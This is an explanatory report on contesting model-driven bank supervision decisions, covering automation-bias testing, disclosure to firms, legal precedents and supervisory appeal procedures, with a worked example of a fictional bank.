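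An examiner should also be able to discover each error with a reasonable amount of work. If the file contains no sign of the mortgage purchase and the examiner can't call the bank, the test measures luck. A fair version would include an unexplained jump in lending and have a colleague play the bank's treasurer if the examiner calls. Some errors should make a bank look too risky and others too safe. It also helps to put the same error in the files of a well-regarded bank and an unpopular one, since a difference in how often examiners catch it would suggest selective adherence.

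Staff should know that the authority runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. A small team outside the department can hold the answer key and remove the test cases before they affect a firm. Copies of closed cases with changed names are safer than altered files of real banks, because an error planted in a real bank's file could end up in its actual score. Examiners should get the answers afterwards. The professionals in the lending experiment complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been correct.

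The test also needs a comparison group. Suppose similar examiners assess the same 200 cases without the model and get 12 of the 20 difficult cases and 150 of the other 180 right. The examiners who used the model got only six of the 20 right, so its wrong outputs probably caused about six more errors. The other eight errors may have nothing to do with automation bias, because the examiners without the model also got eight of the difficult cases wrong.

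In total, the group without the model gets 162 cases right, the group with the model gets 172, and the model alone gets 180. The examiners do better with the model than without it, but worse than if they had accepted its output every time. Instead of ending reviews, the supervisor could have examiners concentrate on scores near a cut-off, or on banks with unusual events, and see whether they then remove more errors than they introduce.

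### Which results to track

The override rate helps to monitor a model, but it can't show whether people override the right outputs. The share of errors caught is more useful, as long as the authority reports it with the share of correct outputs reversed, because an examiner who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, reports these two measures as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. It shows why both are necessary with an example in which the hit rate is 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 58 per cent.

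Another experiment with AI reviewers, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), found the same problem in the final results. Models that reviewed their own answers detected the most errors but did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because they rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different family of models detected fewer errors but improved accuracy. These results don't predict how people behave, but when people review a model's answers, rejecting correct ones can also offset the benefit of catching errors.

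A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading. The examiners reversed only 8 per cent of correct outputs, but this produced 14 new errors, more than twice as many as they corrected. An examiner could reduce the rate to zero by never overriding the model.

The number of wrong results before and after review counts both kinds of mistake equally, but missing a bank close to failure may be much worse than supervising a sound one too closely. In the example, the examiners correct six errors and introduce 14, so review is still worthwhile if correcting an error prevents, on average, more than 2.3 times the harm that a new one causes (14 divided by 6). Supervisors should record the kind and direction of each error, because the six that the examiners corrected might all have been minor.

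The authority can measure automation bias more directly by counting how often examiners abandon a correct initial judgement for a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes this as a way to separate automation bias from other mistakes. This method requires examiners to record a score before they see the output, which may change how they respond. It also misses cases where an examiner would have judged correctly but saw the model's answer before forming a judgement.

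Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If examiners catch 6 of 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 12 to 54 per cent, so a department that caught 8 of 20 has not shown that it is better. If they catch 60 of 200, the interval narrows to about 24 to 37 per cent, but if the model's error rate is 10 per cent, finding 200 errors requires 2,000 outputs. The authority could plant more errors to save time, as most experiments do, but examiners who find a mistake in every second case will soon start looking for them. It could instead combine several smaller tests over a few years, provided that neither the model nor the way staff use it changes much between tests.

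The authority should decide before the test what result would make it redesign the review or withdraw the tool. Otherwise, the people who chose the software will be tempted to decide afterwards that catching 30 per cent of the errors is good enough.

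## What a supervised firm needs in order to contest a result

Examiners who catch most planted errors will still miss information that never reached their files, such as Larkfield's purchase contract. The bank would send the contract if it knew that loan growth had raised its score. But if it receives only a two-line letter giving its score as 3 and announcing closer supervision from January, it can reply that it is a sound bank but can't tell which of its documents would change the examiners' minds.

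### What the supervisor should send

A fuller letter would cover the first six items below. The seventh costs much more to provide and makes sense mainly in disputes over large sums, such as capital add-ons.

| Item | What Larkfield would receive | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that a model's estimate contributed to the score | Ask about the model at all |
| Its own data | Loan growth of 30 per cent, with source and date | Find a double count, or explain a figure that is correct |
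| Method | The inputs, and how the model treats fast growth | Object that purchased loans are not new lending |
| Weight | 30 per cent; examiners 2.4, model 3.4, cut-off 2.5 | Work out how large an error has to be to matter |
| Reasons | The facts, method and law behind the 3 | Argue that the conclusion does not follow |
| Time | 30 days | Find the contract and have someone check the mortgages |
| A working copy | A version of the model that runs with other inputs | Measure how far the result depends on one assumption |

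The weight takes little effort to supply but is easily overlooked. With it, Larkfield can calculate that its score falls to 2 if the model's estimate drops below about 2.73, so it doesn't have to prove that the estimate should have matched the examiners' judgment. A bank that doesn't know the weight might spend its 30 days contesting a figure that could never have changed the result.

### Explanations, reasons and advice

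The supervisor could give Larkfield the technical explanation that loan growth added 0.9 to the model's estimate, but that would be true whether or not the growth was a sign of careless lending. In a statement of reasons, the supervisor would have to take a view, for example that Larkfield has lent faster than it can check its borrowers, and name the evidence and the rule that make this a ground for closer supervision. Larkfield can use the contract to respond to that view.

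A statement of reasons also has to address evidence the firm has already sent. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), as it was then called, advised the health service in England and Wales on which drugs were worth their cost. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the Court of Appeal told NICE to make a new decision on an osteoporosis drug. NICE had dismissed results from a subgroup of patients in the manufacturer's trial without adequately explaining why that subgroup was unsuitable.

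The supervisor might instead write that with growth below 12 per cent, the model's estimate would have been 2.7 and Larkfield would have scored 2. This advice, known as recourse, helps a bank that really has lent too fast, but it gives Larkfield no grounds for disputing the result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat contestability as the counterpart of recourse and formally define the grounds for it.

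### Formal definitions and a worked example

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three versions of a yes-or-no decision. Here, let y be 1 if a bank is seriously weak and 0 if it is not. The supervisor wants to know y but can't observe it.

- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The supervisor restricts the bank if it is weak and leaves it alone otherwise.
- The epistemically correct decision is the right one given the features x that the supervisor measures. If p(x) is the true probability that a bank with those features is weak, then d(x) = 1 when p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ reflects how much risk of a mistake the supervisor accepts.
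- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 when p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is the recorded data, and either can be wrong.

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

Suppose the threshold for restricting a firm is 20 per cent. In the earlier example, 18 of the 67 flagged firms were weak, or 27 per cent, so the supervisor restricts all 67. This is epistemically correct if the model's features don't distinguish those firms. But of the 21 firms that could produce a purchase contract, only one was weak, or 5 per cent. The contract is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, which is information outside the model that moves the probability to the other side of the threshold. If the supervisor accepts the contracts, it restricts 29 sound firms instead of 49 and releases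 one weak firm, so it makes 30 wrong decisions instead of 49.

Freiesleben and colleagues give a general theorem that extra evidence, used optimally, does not raise the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a plain count of mistakes only if the threshold is 50 per cent. A threshold of 20 per cent implies that missing a weak bank is four times as bad as restricting a sound one, and extra evidence then can't raise the expected total of mistakes weighted in that ratio. In the example, the weighted total falls from 49 to 33 (29 plus 4).

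Errors in the data are easier to contest. If a typing error turns a bank's growth of 6 per cent into 60, the model's estimate of the probability that the bank is weak might rise from 8 per cent to 40. The bank only has to prove the true figure, because a supervisor that relied on the model's first result can hardly dismiss the corrected one by calling the model unreliable.

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same firm. For example, the developers might train the ranking model 20 times with equally defensible choices, such as different random starting values, and find that 13 versions would restrict Larkfield and seven would not. Only one answer is correct, so either seven or 13 versions are wrong, and a version picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of misjudging Larkfield. That minimum can never exceed 50 per cent.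 Taken alone, multiplicity shows that a result is fragile, which is a good reason for a person to look again but a weak reason to reverse it, although Freiesleben and colleagues list it among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal. The case for reversal is stronger if the version in use disagrees with most of the others.

Common explanation tools provide less than any of these. LIME, for example, uses a simple linear formula to approximate a complicated model near a single case. If LIME showed that more capital made Larkfield look riskier, a banker would rightly suspect an error. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if the banker's intuition is correct, its conflict with LIME's output establishes only that the model is wrong somewhere near Larkfield's figures. Most models are wrong somewhere, and the result for Larkfield itself may still be right.

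This matters for Project Noor, in which the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is developing explanation tools for supervisors. At the launch, the BIS described a planned prototype for examining the AI models that banks use, but gave no test results, so there is no evidence yet from the project that such tools help anyone find a wrong result. The prototype would also help a supervisor question a bank, whereas Larkfield needs to question its supervisor. A supervisor could use a finished tool on its own models, but the output would still be an explanation, with the limits just described.

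The definitions come from work on people who apply for loans or sit exams. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct answer, and leave open what happens when interests conflict. A weak bank would prefer the wrong answer, and it chooses which documents to send, so the supervisor should check a contract before accepting it, for example by asking the seller of the mortgages to confirm the sale.

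### Methods that firms saw too late

Courts have dealt with undisclosed models mostly outside finance. In 2005 the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued a rule that let truck drivers drive for 11 hours a day, and it used a model of crash risk to justify the longer hours. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v FMCSA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had given interested parties no opportunity to comment on the model's methodology and had not explained critical elements of it. In an opinion by Judge Garland, the court rejected the drivers' own objections and ruled for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

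The court struck down the 11-hour limit and a provision that let drivers restart their weekly count after 34 hours off duty, but FMCSA soon allowed both again in an interim rule. The D.C. Circuit (2013) later described its 2007 ruling as resting on "two technical shortcomings". Someone who wins because an agency hid its method gains a chance to argue about the method, but the agency may still reach the same result. The case also concerned a general rule, which is open to public comment under American law, whereas a score for one bank is not.

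The delivery company UPS had a different problem, because it saw one version of a model and the authority then used another. On 30 January 2013 the European Commission prohibited UPS from buying its competitor TNT for €5.2 billion, since it expected the purchase to weaken competition in 15 countries. The decisive evidence was an econometric model of how prices vary with market concentration. The Commission changed the model considerably after UPS had seen it, and gave UPS no opportunity to comment on the changes.

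In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission's prohibition of UPS's deal was void. Once the Commission has sent a company its objections, it must show the company any substantive change to a model it intends to rely on and let the company comment. UPS had to show only that it had lost a chance, even a slight one, to defend itself better, not that the Commission would otherwise have approved the deal. The judges reasoned that a stricter test would weaken the Commission's incentive to be open about its models.

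The ruling came too late for UPS to buy TNT, which FedEx had bought in 2016 (Jones Day, 2019). The principle also covers only models on which the authority intends to base its decision, so it would be hard to apply to a ranking used just to choose which firms to examine.

Larkfield's supervisor should keep track of versions. If the bank has already received its letter when the developers change how the model treats growth, the bank needs the new version and more time. It doesn't need more time if they only correct a spelling mistake in the documentation.

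### A model that a company could read but not run

NICE recommended Eisai's Alzheimer's drug only for patients whose disease was moderately severe, partly because a computer model showed that treating milder cases cost too much. NICE gave Eisai a read-only copy of the model, so the company could inspect the formulas and data but could not change an assumption and recalculate.

With a read-only copy of the recession model, Larkfield could find the formula that assumes its growth rate will continue, but it could not easily show that this formula accounts for the disputed €100 million of its €300 million projected loss.

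According to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, a summary of the 2008 judgment, NICE argued that checking the model's quality was its own job, not the companies'. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, which is the validation defence in another setting, because fairness required that Eisai could test the model's reliability for itself. NICE also expected two or three months of delay, but the judges thought conditions and time limits could deal with this. The Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* concludes from the case that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness.

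The court left the existing guidance in force while NICE reconsidered it. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE had to release the working model to everyone it had consulted and give them 42 days to review it and respond. After failing to get a further appeal, NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

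The High Court set a limit on that duty in *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), an earlier stage of the osteoporosis dispute. A professor had supplied equations for predicting fractures on condition that they stayed confidential. NICE withheld even a read-only copy of the model, because a reader could have worked out the equations from the results in the spreadsheet. The committee that made the recommendation had not seen the model either.

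Mr Justice Holman held that the Eisai judgment had not abolished confidentiality. In Eisai, the health department had commissioned and paid for the model, and the contract did not stop NICE from disclosing it. In this case, NICE had expressly promised confidentiality. He ruled that NICE should not normally make such promises, but may do so exceptionally if the material is important enough and it has tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. The promise should be as narrow as possible, and afterwards NICE must keep taking all reasonable steps to get permission. NICE had not done so. The professor had offered to meet the chief executive to discuss terms, but the chief executive sent a telephone number and never arranged a meeting.

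### Calculations that use competitors' secrets

Unlike Larkfield's score, some results depend on other firms' figures as well as the firm's own. Banks in the EU's banking union pay into a fund for dealing with failing banks, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) calculates each bank's share. Part of the calculation sorts banks into groups, called bins, for various measures of risk. A bank's share therefore depends on how its figures compare with those of its competitors, which are confidential.

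Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, challenged the 2017 levy set by the Single Resolution Board (SRB). The EU's General Court annulled it in 2020, partly because the bank could not verify the amount. In *Commission v Landesbank Baden-Württemberg and Single Resolution Board* (2021), the Court of Justice also annulled the levy but required less disclosure from the SRB. It held that an authority demanding money need not provide all the information needed to check its calculation if this would reveal other firms' business secrets. The authority must still disclose its method and enough information for the bank to understand, in essence, how its situation compared with that of the others. The SRB had not done so, because it had published neither the limits of the bins nor the values of the related indicators, although it could have published both without revealing competitors' secrets.

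Suppose the limits for bin 8 are 12 and 14 per cent, and the SRB has put a bank with a ratio of 11.8 per cent there. Once the bank knows the limits, it can see that it belongs in bin 7. But if somebody mistyped three competitors' ratios, the limits may be wrong, and the published figures may not reveal the mistake. The Court of Justice accepted that anonymised data will not let every bank detect every error. It left checking for such errors to the EU courts, which can order the SRB to produce the underlying data and can keep the data confidential where necessary.

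Disputes continued after the ruling. Agence Europe reported that the General Court later annulled the 2021 levies of seven banks because the SRB had not adequately explained the target amount it divided among them. A bank can have a full explanation of how an authority divided a total without knowing how the authority arrived at that total.

### What the ECB owes a bank

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees good administration, including the rights to be heard, to see one's file and to be given reasons for a decision. Article 22 of the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a banking supervisor sets out all three rights for the banks it supervises.

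The ECB must hear a bank before it takes a supervisory decision and may rely only on objections on which the bank has been able to comment. Under the ECB's 2014 framework regulation, the bank normally has two weeks to comment in writing, which the ECB can extend on request or shorten to three working days in particular circumstances. In an emergency that threatens significant damage to the financial system, the ECB can decide provisionally and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards. The bank may see the ECB's file on the case, except for other parties' business secrets and confidential information, and the ECB must give reasons for every decision.

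These rights attach to decisions, so they are more useful to Larkfield in a dispute over a capital requirement than in one over a score. Even then, Larkfield's access to the file may be incomplete, because the framework regulation allows "confidential information" to include the ECB's internal documents, which could include an examiner's note with a model's estimate of 3.4. The UPS judgment supports disclosing that estimate if the ECB intends to base its decision on it. The safest course for the ECB would be to put the estimate in its statement of objections to the bank, so that the bank doesn't have to look for it in the file.

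Two weeks is long enough to send a contract but short for testing a model, and Eisai received six. The ECB can extend the period, and it should do so readily for a bank that gets a working copy of the model.

### Gaming, secrecy and restricted access

Banks might game the ranking formula if they knew it, which is a reason to withhold it and to limit what a letter about a score discloses. The supervisor can tell Larkfield that its growth of 30 per cent raised its score without giving the growth rate at which scores start to rise.

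Test access is harder to contain. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let a person run the model with a limited set of other inputs. But if Larkfield may try any growth rate between 0 and 100 per cent, it can locate a cut-off to within one percentage point in seven tests, because each test halves the range. Limiting the number of tests would therefore do little to prevent this. The supervisor could instead let the bank test only figures it can document, such as growth without the purchased loans, or have an official run the tests and report the results.

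Delaying release can also help. A supervisor that changes its model every year can release last year's version in full without revealing much about the next one. But the firm must receive the model while it can still object, and the delay does little to prevent gaming if the model stays the same for a decade. Gaming is also a concern when supervisors publish stress-test models, because a bank could use the formulas to choose assets that look safe only in the test.

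Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because the information often belongs to someone else. Competition authorities use two arrangements that a financial supervisor could copy. In a data room, a firm's advisers examine confidential data on the authority's premises or on a secure computer, and take away only results that an official has checked. In a confidentiality ring, named people receive the documents after promising not to pass them on. Mr Justice Holman suggested something close to a ring when he wrote that NICE could have sought undertakings from named representatives of each organisation it consulted.

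Either arrangement can separate the evidence from the people who understand it. If only outside lawyers and economists can see how the model treated Larkfield, they may notice the jump in lending without knowing about the purchase, while the bank's treasurer, who knows about the purchase, can't see the evidence. The supervisor should therefore give the bank its own data and restrict only the rest. It should also expect few small banks to use these arrangements. If a team of economists costs €150,000 and closer supervision costs Larkfield €100,000 a year, the bank will probably pay for the supervision.

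Vendor secrecy is the weakest of the three objections, since the supervisor can negotiate before it buys. Eisai and Servier show how much depends on the terms. Larkfield's supervisor could require every supplier to allow disclosure to affected firms that promise confidentiality, and choose another supplier if the first refuses. If it has already bought a system, it can ask again for permission to disclose, and more seriously than NICE did. If the supplier still refuses, the supervisor should exclude the output from the decision or support the same conclusion with evidence it can disclose. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals may be costly and may expose proprietary information, but they question whether an organisation should automate a decision it can't make contestable.

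### Records for text from a language model

The finding that Larkfield's lending "has outpaced its credit controls" raises a different difficulty. A scoring model will usually return 3.4 again if someone enters the same figures. A language model may produce a different sentence from the same request, and the supplier may have replaced the version that wrote the first one. Rerunning the system is therefore a poor way to find out what happened. The supervisor has to keep records at the time:

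- the model's exact version and settings, including any that control randomness;
- the full prompt, with the standing instructions that the software adds out of the examiner's sight;
- the documents that the system retrieved, as they stood on that day;
- the text that the model produced, before anyone edited it;
- each human edit, with the editor's name and the time, and the final approval.

Suppose the examiner's notes on Larkfield read "loans up 30 per cent; review of credit controls not yet done". The system also retrieved an old finding about another bank, whose controls had failed. The model combined the two into a criticism of Larkfield's controls, and the examiner approved it after changing a couple of words. Records of these steps would let an official see within minutes that nobody had examined Larkfield's controls. With only the final text, Larkfield would have to answer an unsupported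 criticism by proving that its controls were adequate.

Larkfield doesn't need all of these records. The retrieved finding contains another bank's confidential information, and the prompt may contain notes on several others. The supervisor can tell Larkfield which of its own documents support the sentence, and keep the full record for a reviewer who is allowed to see it.

If asked afterwards why it wrote the sentence, the language model would generate a new and probably plausible text that may not describe how it produced the sentence. Its answer would therefore not fill a gap in the records. The examiner has to give the reasons, and should delete the sentence if nothing in Larkfield's file supports it.

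## Hearing the challenge and correcting what it reveals

Larkfield uses its 30 days to send the supervisor the purchase contract and an outside check of the mortgages. The outcome depends on who reads them. If the team that runs the model does, it will probably reply that 3.4 is the correct estimate for a bank whose loans grew by 30 per cent.

### Who decides

The examiners who scored the bank should usually answer first, since they know the file and can fix a double count in an afternoon. If they stand by the score, Larkfield needs someone else to hear its challenge. Since 1994, the Riegle Act has set a minimum in American law by requiring the federal banking agencies to offer an internal appeal to an official who does not report, directly or indirectly, to the person who made the decision.

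This rule only stops people from reviewing their superiors' decisions. A boss can still review a junior examiner's decision, and the head of the modelling team can hear Larkfield's appeal as long as he doesn't report to the person who made the decision. For a model-driven conclusion, a supervisor should therefore also require that the reviewer did not build, buy or approve the model.

The FDIC has recently gone well beyond the minimum. A committee of its board members and senior officials used to have the final say on appeals. Under its *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, which the board approved in January 2026, a separate Office of Supervisory Appeals now decides appeals in panels of three. Each panel needs at least one member with bank supervision experience and one who has worked in the industry. Current FDIC employees cannot serve. The office opened on 4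 August 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*, and has no track record yet.

Judging by the biographies the FDIC published, all three of the first reviewing officials used to work for the agency, although two came from senior jobs at a bank and a consultancy. Former examiners know where examinations go wrong, and the FDIC rejected a proposal to bar them for three years because it would have made the office harder to staff. But with three officials and panels of three, one conflict of interest leaves a panel short. The FDIC's chairperson may then appoint a temporary third member or let the other two decide.

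The office's independence also depends on the board that created it. The FDIC set up a similar office in January 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, before it heard any appeals.

The ECB's reviewers are independent but cannot overturn its decisions. Under Article 24 of the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, a bank can ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine a decision. The board's members must be experts who are not current staff of the ECB or the national authorities. The ECB's Supervisory Board must take the board's opinion into account but may then propose the same decision again. A bank can also go to the EU courts, with or without asking for this review first.

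In the United Kingdom, the FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee decides contested penalties. It is a committee of the FCA's board, made up largely of outsiders and separate from the investigators. Since late 2021, FCA executives have made many other decisions, including whether to restrict a firm's business. A firm that disagrees with either kind of decision can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the FCA.

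None of these bodies has to include anyone who understands statistical models. A panel of former bankers can judge whether a mortgage purchase explains Larkfield's growth, but it may struggle to tell whether a recession model counts falling house prices twice. The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's current appeals system. The new system would let reviewers consult specialists from across the agency and, where possible, choose ones who had no substantial part in the original decision. When an appeal concerns a model, the people who validated it should also be excluded.

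### Who has to prove what

At the FDIC, the bank bears the burden of proof on every point, even on whether it filed in time. Two organisations that commented on the draft wanted the FDIC to bear the burden instead, and one argued that a bank would otherwise win only if the examiners were clearly wrong. The FDIC kept the rule, which it considers normal for appeals, but said that a "preponderance of the evidence" standard was generally consistent with its past practice. Under that standard, a bank wins if its version is more likely than not, so the burden decides only cases where the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

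Evidence about models is often missing. Larkfield can prove that it bought the mortgages because it has the contract, but it can't prove how the model treated them. The FDIC's procedure gives banks no right to demand documents, although they see what the examiners' division submits to the panel. Dividing the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence would be fairer. The supervisor would first have to show which version of the model it used, which inputs it used, and how much weight it gave the output. Larkfield would then have to show what the model got wrong or left out. If nobody kept a record of the version, the supervisor should drop the output from its case.

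The supervisor should also have to disclose how often such outputs have been right. In the earlier example, only 18 of the 67 flagged firms (27 per cent) were weak, so a supervisor that had to prove weakness with the flag alone would lose all 67 cases, including those 18. A flagged firm that has to prove it is sound could cite the same percentage in its favour, but only if it knows the figure.

### How closely the reviewer looks

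Suppose the reviewer enters Larkfield's figures into the model again and gets 3.4. This shows that nobody mistyped the result the first time, but it doesn't show whether Larkfield is risky, because the model would return 3.4 for those figures whether or not the bank is risky. If all 67 flagged firms appealed and the reviewer reran the model for each, the model would flag all 67 again, including the 49 sound ones.

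Deferring to the model has the same effect. If a reviewer asked only whether the examiners could reasonably rely on a validated model, the answer would be yes for all 49 sound firms. They would all lose their challenges, and the authority would learn nothing that its validators hadn't already told it. Using a second model is no better if it also lacks a field for purchased loans.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, ask whether an algorithmic review would "simply result in the same decision". It would, unless someone changes something first. Rerunning the model is useful after the reviewer has removed a double count or taken out the purchased loans, because the difference between the two results shows how much the error affected the output.

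So the reviewer has to look at Larkfield itself, and the standard of review determines how freely they can replace the original score with their own. Suppose the reviewer reads the contract and concludes that a score of 2 is probably right, but that a sensible examiner could still have chosen 3. A reviewer who decides afresh (*de novo* review) changes the score to 2, while one who asks only whether the original score was reasonable leaves it at 3.

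The OCC's current guidance doesn't specify a standard of review. The OCC now thinks this has led banks to believe that appeals aren't worth the trouble, and it has proposed fresh review. The main drawback, which the OCC mentions, is that examiners often know more about the subject than the people hearing the appeal, who may therefore replace a correct finding with a wrong one. At the Federal Reserve, a first panel decides afresh, and a second panel then asks whether the first panel's decision was reasonable. This works only if the first panel looks beyond the model's output, because the second panel may find it reasonable for the first to have merely rerun the model.

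FDIC panels defer to neither side, but they cannot overturn a result if doing so would be inconsistent with FDIC policy, including its examination manuals. If Larkfield's supervisor had the same rule, and its manual prescribed the formula that gives the model a 30 per cent weight, a panel could perhaps correct the growth figure but not disregard the model. An objection to the formula itself would count as a request to change policy, and at the FDIC such requests go to the chairperson's office. An authority can therefore prevent its appeals panel from setting a model aside by writing the model into its manual. To avoid this, the authority should state in the manual that examiners and reviewers may depart from the model's output when it doesn't fit the firm.

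Under the FDIC's rules, the panel considers facts as they existed when the examiners decided, even if they are discovered later. Larkfield could therefore use the mortgage purchase, which came before the score. But it would have to send the contract to the head of the examiners' division at the first stage, since the panel normally refuses evidence that the division head has not seen.

The EU courts check points of law fully but review the ECB's technical assessments more cautiously. A long dispute over French savings accounts shows the limits of this review. Several French banks pass on part of the money in these accounts to a state institution, and they asked the ECB to exclude that part from their leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets. The ECB refused in 2016. In 2018 the General Court annulled the refusals, partly because the ECB had not examined closely enough how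 such savings behave. The ECB then granted Crédit lyonnais only part of the exclusion it wanted, and the General Court annulled that decision too. In *European Central Bank v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), the Court of Justice reversed the second ruling because the General Court had substituted its own assessment for the ECB's.

On that approach, a court could annul a decision against Larkfield because nobody at the ECB had considered the contract, but it would not read the contract itself and give the bank a 2. The French dispute took seven years, which is another reason for an internal reviewer to look at the merits properly.

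### Whether the measure waits

Appeals inside an agency are faster, but not always fast enough. At the FDIC, a bank has 60 days to ask the head of the examiners' division for a review, and the division head has 45 days to answer. The bank then has 30 days to appeal to a panel, which meets within 90 days and has another 45 to issue its decision. The whole process can take 270 days, or up to 180 if the bank files both requests immediately. If Larkfield's score lasts a year and the bank wins after nine months, it gets only three months of lighter supervision.

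In most of these systems, an appeal does not automatically suspend the measure, so it can apply while the appeal is heard. The ECB's Governing Council can suspend a decision if the Administrative Board of Review proposes it. In the United Kingdom, a contested FCA penalty normally waits until the Upper Tribunal has ruled, but an urgent restriction on a firm's business can apply at once unless the tribunal suspends it.

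The OCC has proposed three conditions for suspending a measure at a bank's request. Waiting must not create a risk of immediate financial harm to a bank, the measure must impose costs before the appeal ends, and the delay must not harm the public interest. The OCC reasons that a bank that has already paid for an expensive new compliance system can't recover that money by winning its appeal. It would ask small banks for less proof of the burden.

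Closer supervision of Larkfield would probably meet these conditions. It is harder to say whether the lending cap would. If the examiners are right about Larkfield's credit controls, nine months of unrestricted lending could add a lot of bad loans. If they are wrong, the cap will have made Larkfield turn away good borrowers who won't come back.

At the FDIC, the head of the examiners' division decides whether to suspend a measure, even after the appeal reaches the independent panel. One commenter wanted the panel to decide. The FDIC agreed that this would be more independent but considered the decision a matter of supervisory judgement. It did add a requirement that the division head weigh the possible harm on both sides.

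Until the appeal is over, the supervisor can take a middle course and apply the conclusion it would have reached without the disputed model output. The examiners' own score for Larkfield was 2.4, so the bank would be treated as a 2. If they had scored it 2.8 on their own evidence, it would remain a 3 and have little to gain from a suspension.

### What follows if the firm wins

A reviewer may be able to replace the decision, cancel it, send it back or only advise. The table compares the main routes.

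| Route | Who decides | How closely | What a successful firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, internal | Administrative Board of Review (outside experts) | Procedure and substance, with respect for the ECB's discretion | An opinion that the ECB must consider |
| EU courts | Judges | Fully on law, cautiously on technical assessments | Annulment; the ECB decides again |
| Federal Reserve | Two internal panels in turn | Afresh, then for reasonableness | A changed finding |
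| OCC, current | A senior official of the division, the ombudsman, or both in turn | No stated standard | A full or partial win |
| FDIC | Panel of three from outside the agency | Afresh, within FDIC policy | The panel's own finding |
| FCA penalties | Regulatory Decisions Committee, then the Upper Tribunal | The tribunal hears the case afresh, with new evidence | The outcome the tribunal thinks appropriate |
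| FCA restrictions on a firm | Usually executives, then the Upper Tribunal | The tribunal makes its own findings of fact | A direction to the FCA to reconsider |

If a case goes back to the authority, the official who decides again should not simply rerun the model. A reviewer who changes Larkfield's 3 to a 2 should also correct the growth figure's effects on the capital estimate, the finding and the lending cap. The bank's file should include a note about the correction, because the model may produce another high estimate next year from the same jump in lending.

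The OCC's proposal would bar the agency from imposing a substantially similar decision on the same underlying facts after a bank wins a challenge. The OCC intended the rule to protect banks from examiners who resent losing, but it would apply just as well to a model that produces the same output again.

Banks can't bring some model-driven conclusions to a reviewer. The FDIC lets banks appeal anything that affects the "nature and level of supervisory oversight", which would cover Larkfield's score. But once the FDIC has told a bank in writing that it plans formal enforcement over an unsafe practice, the bank can't start a supervisory appeal about the underlying facts. It has to contest them in the enforcement proceedings instead, where, according to one commenter, the judges defer to examiners.

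The OCC's proposal excludes the scheduling of examinations, preliminary conclusions and "supervisory observations" from appeal. Observations may become more common because the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule in August 2026 that limits when examiners may require a bank to fix something. The National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that examiners must now connect most such demands to a practice that could materially harm the bank or to an actual breach of the law. An observation needs no such connection, because the bank does not have to act on it. The sentence about Larkfield's credit controls could remain as an observation that the bank can't appeal, and a drafting tool could then retrieve it next year.

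### How often banks appeal, and how often they win

Very few banks appeal. Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor who studied American bank appeals, found the procedures "sometimes dysfunctional and seldom used". Her paper *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2014) recommended direct access to an appeals body outside the examination staff, a clear and rigorous standard of review, and detailed publication of every decision. CU Times' *NCUA's Appeals Process Unappealing* (2014) reported that she counted 157 decided appeals at the OCC, 63 at the FDIC, 25 at the Federal Reserve and six at the credit union regulator. These counts may not cover the same years, so they are a poor basis for ranking the agencies.

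The OCC has published the most useful recent numbers:

| Appeals at the OCC | Period | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals to the ombudsman | 2024 | 11 | Supervisors won 10; one was split |
| Referrals for suspected lending discrimination | 2017–2024 | 12 | Supervisors won all 12 |
| Ratings of large loans shared by several banks, first stage | 2021–2024 | 30 | Supervisors won about 80% |

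The 11 appeals in 2024 came from a pool of 1,040 supervised institutions, a rate of about 1 per cent. The American Banker opinion article *Fear of Retaliation Stifles Banks' Appeals to Regulators* used Hill's data to count 22 OCC appeals from 2010 to 2012, when the agency supervised more than 1,600 banks. That is slightly under 0.5 per cent a year. The rate has apparently doubled since then, though from a low base.

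Eleven appeals without a clear win do not show that the reviewer was biased. The examiners may have been right, and good objections may have succeeded informally, as the OCC encourages, before anybody filed an appeal. The sample is also small. Even if each appeal had a one-in-five chance of complete success, a year with 11 appeals would produce no complete successes about 9 per cent of the time (0.8 to the eleventh power).

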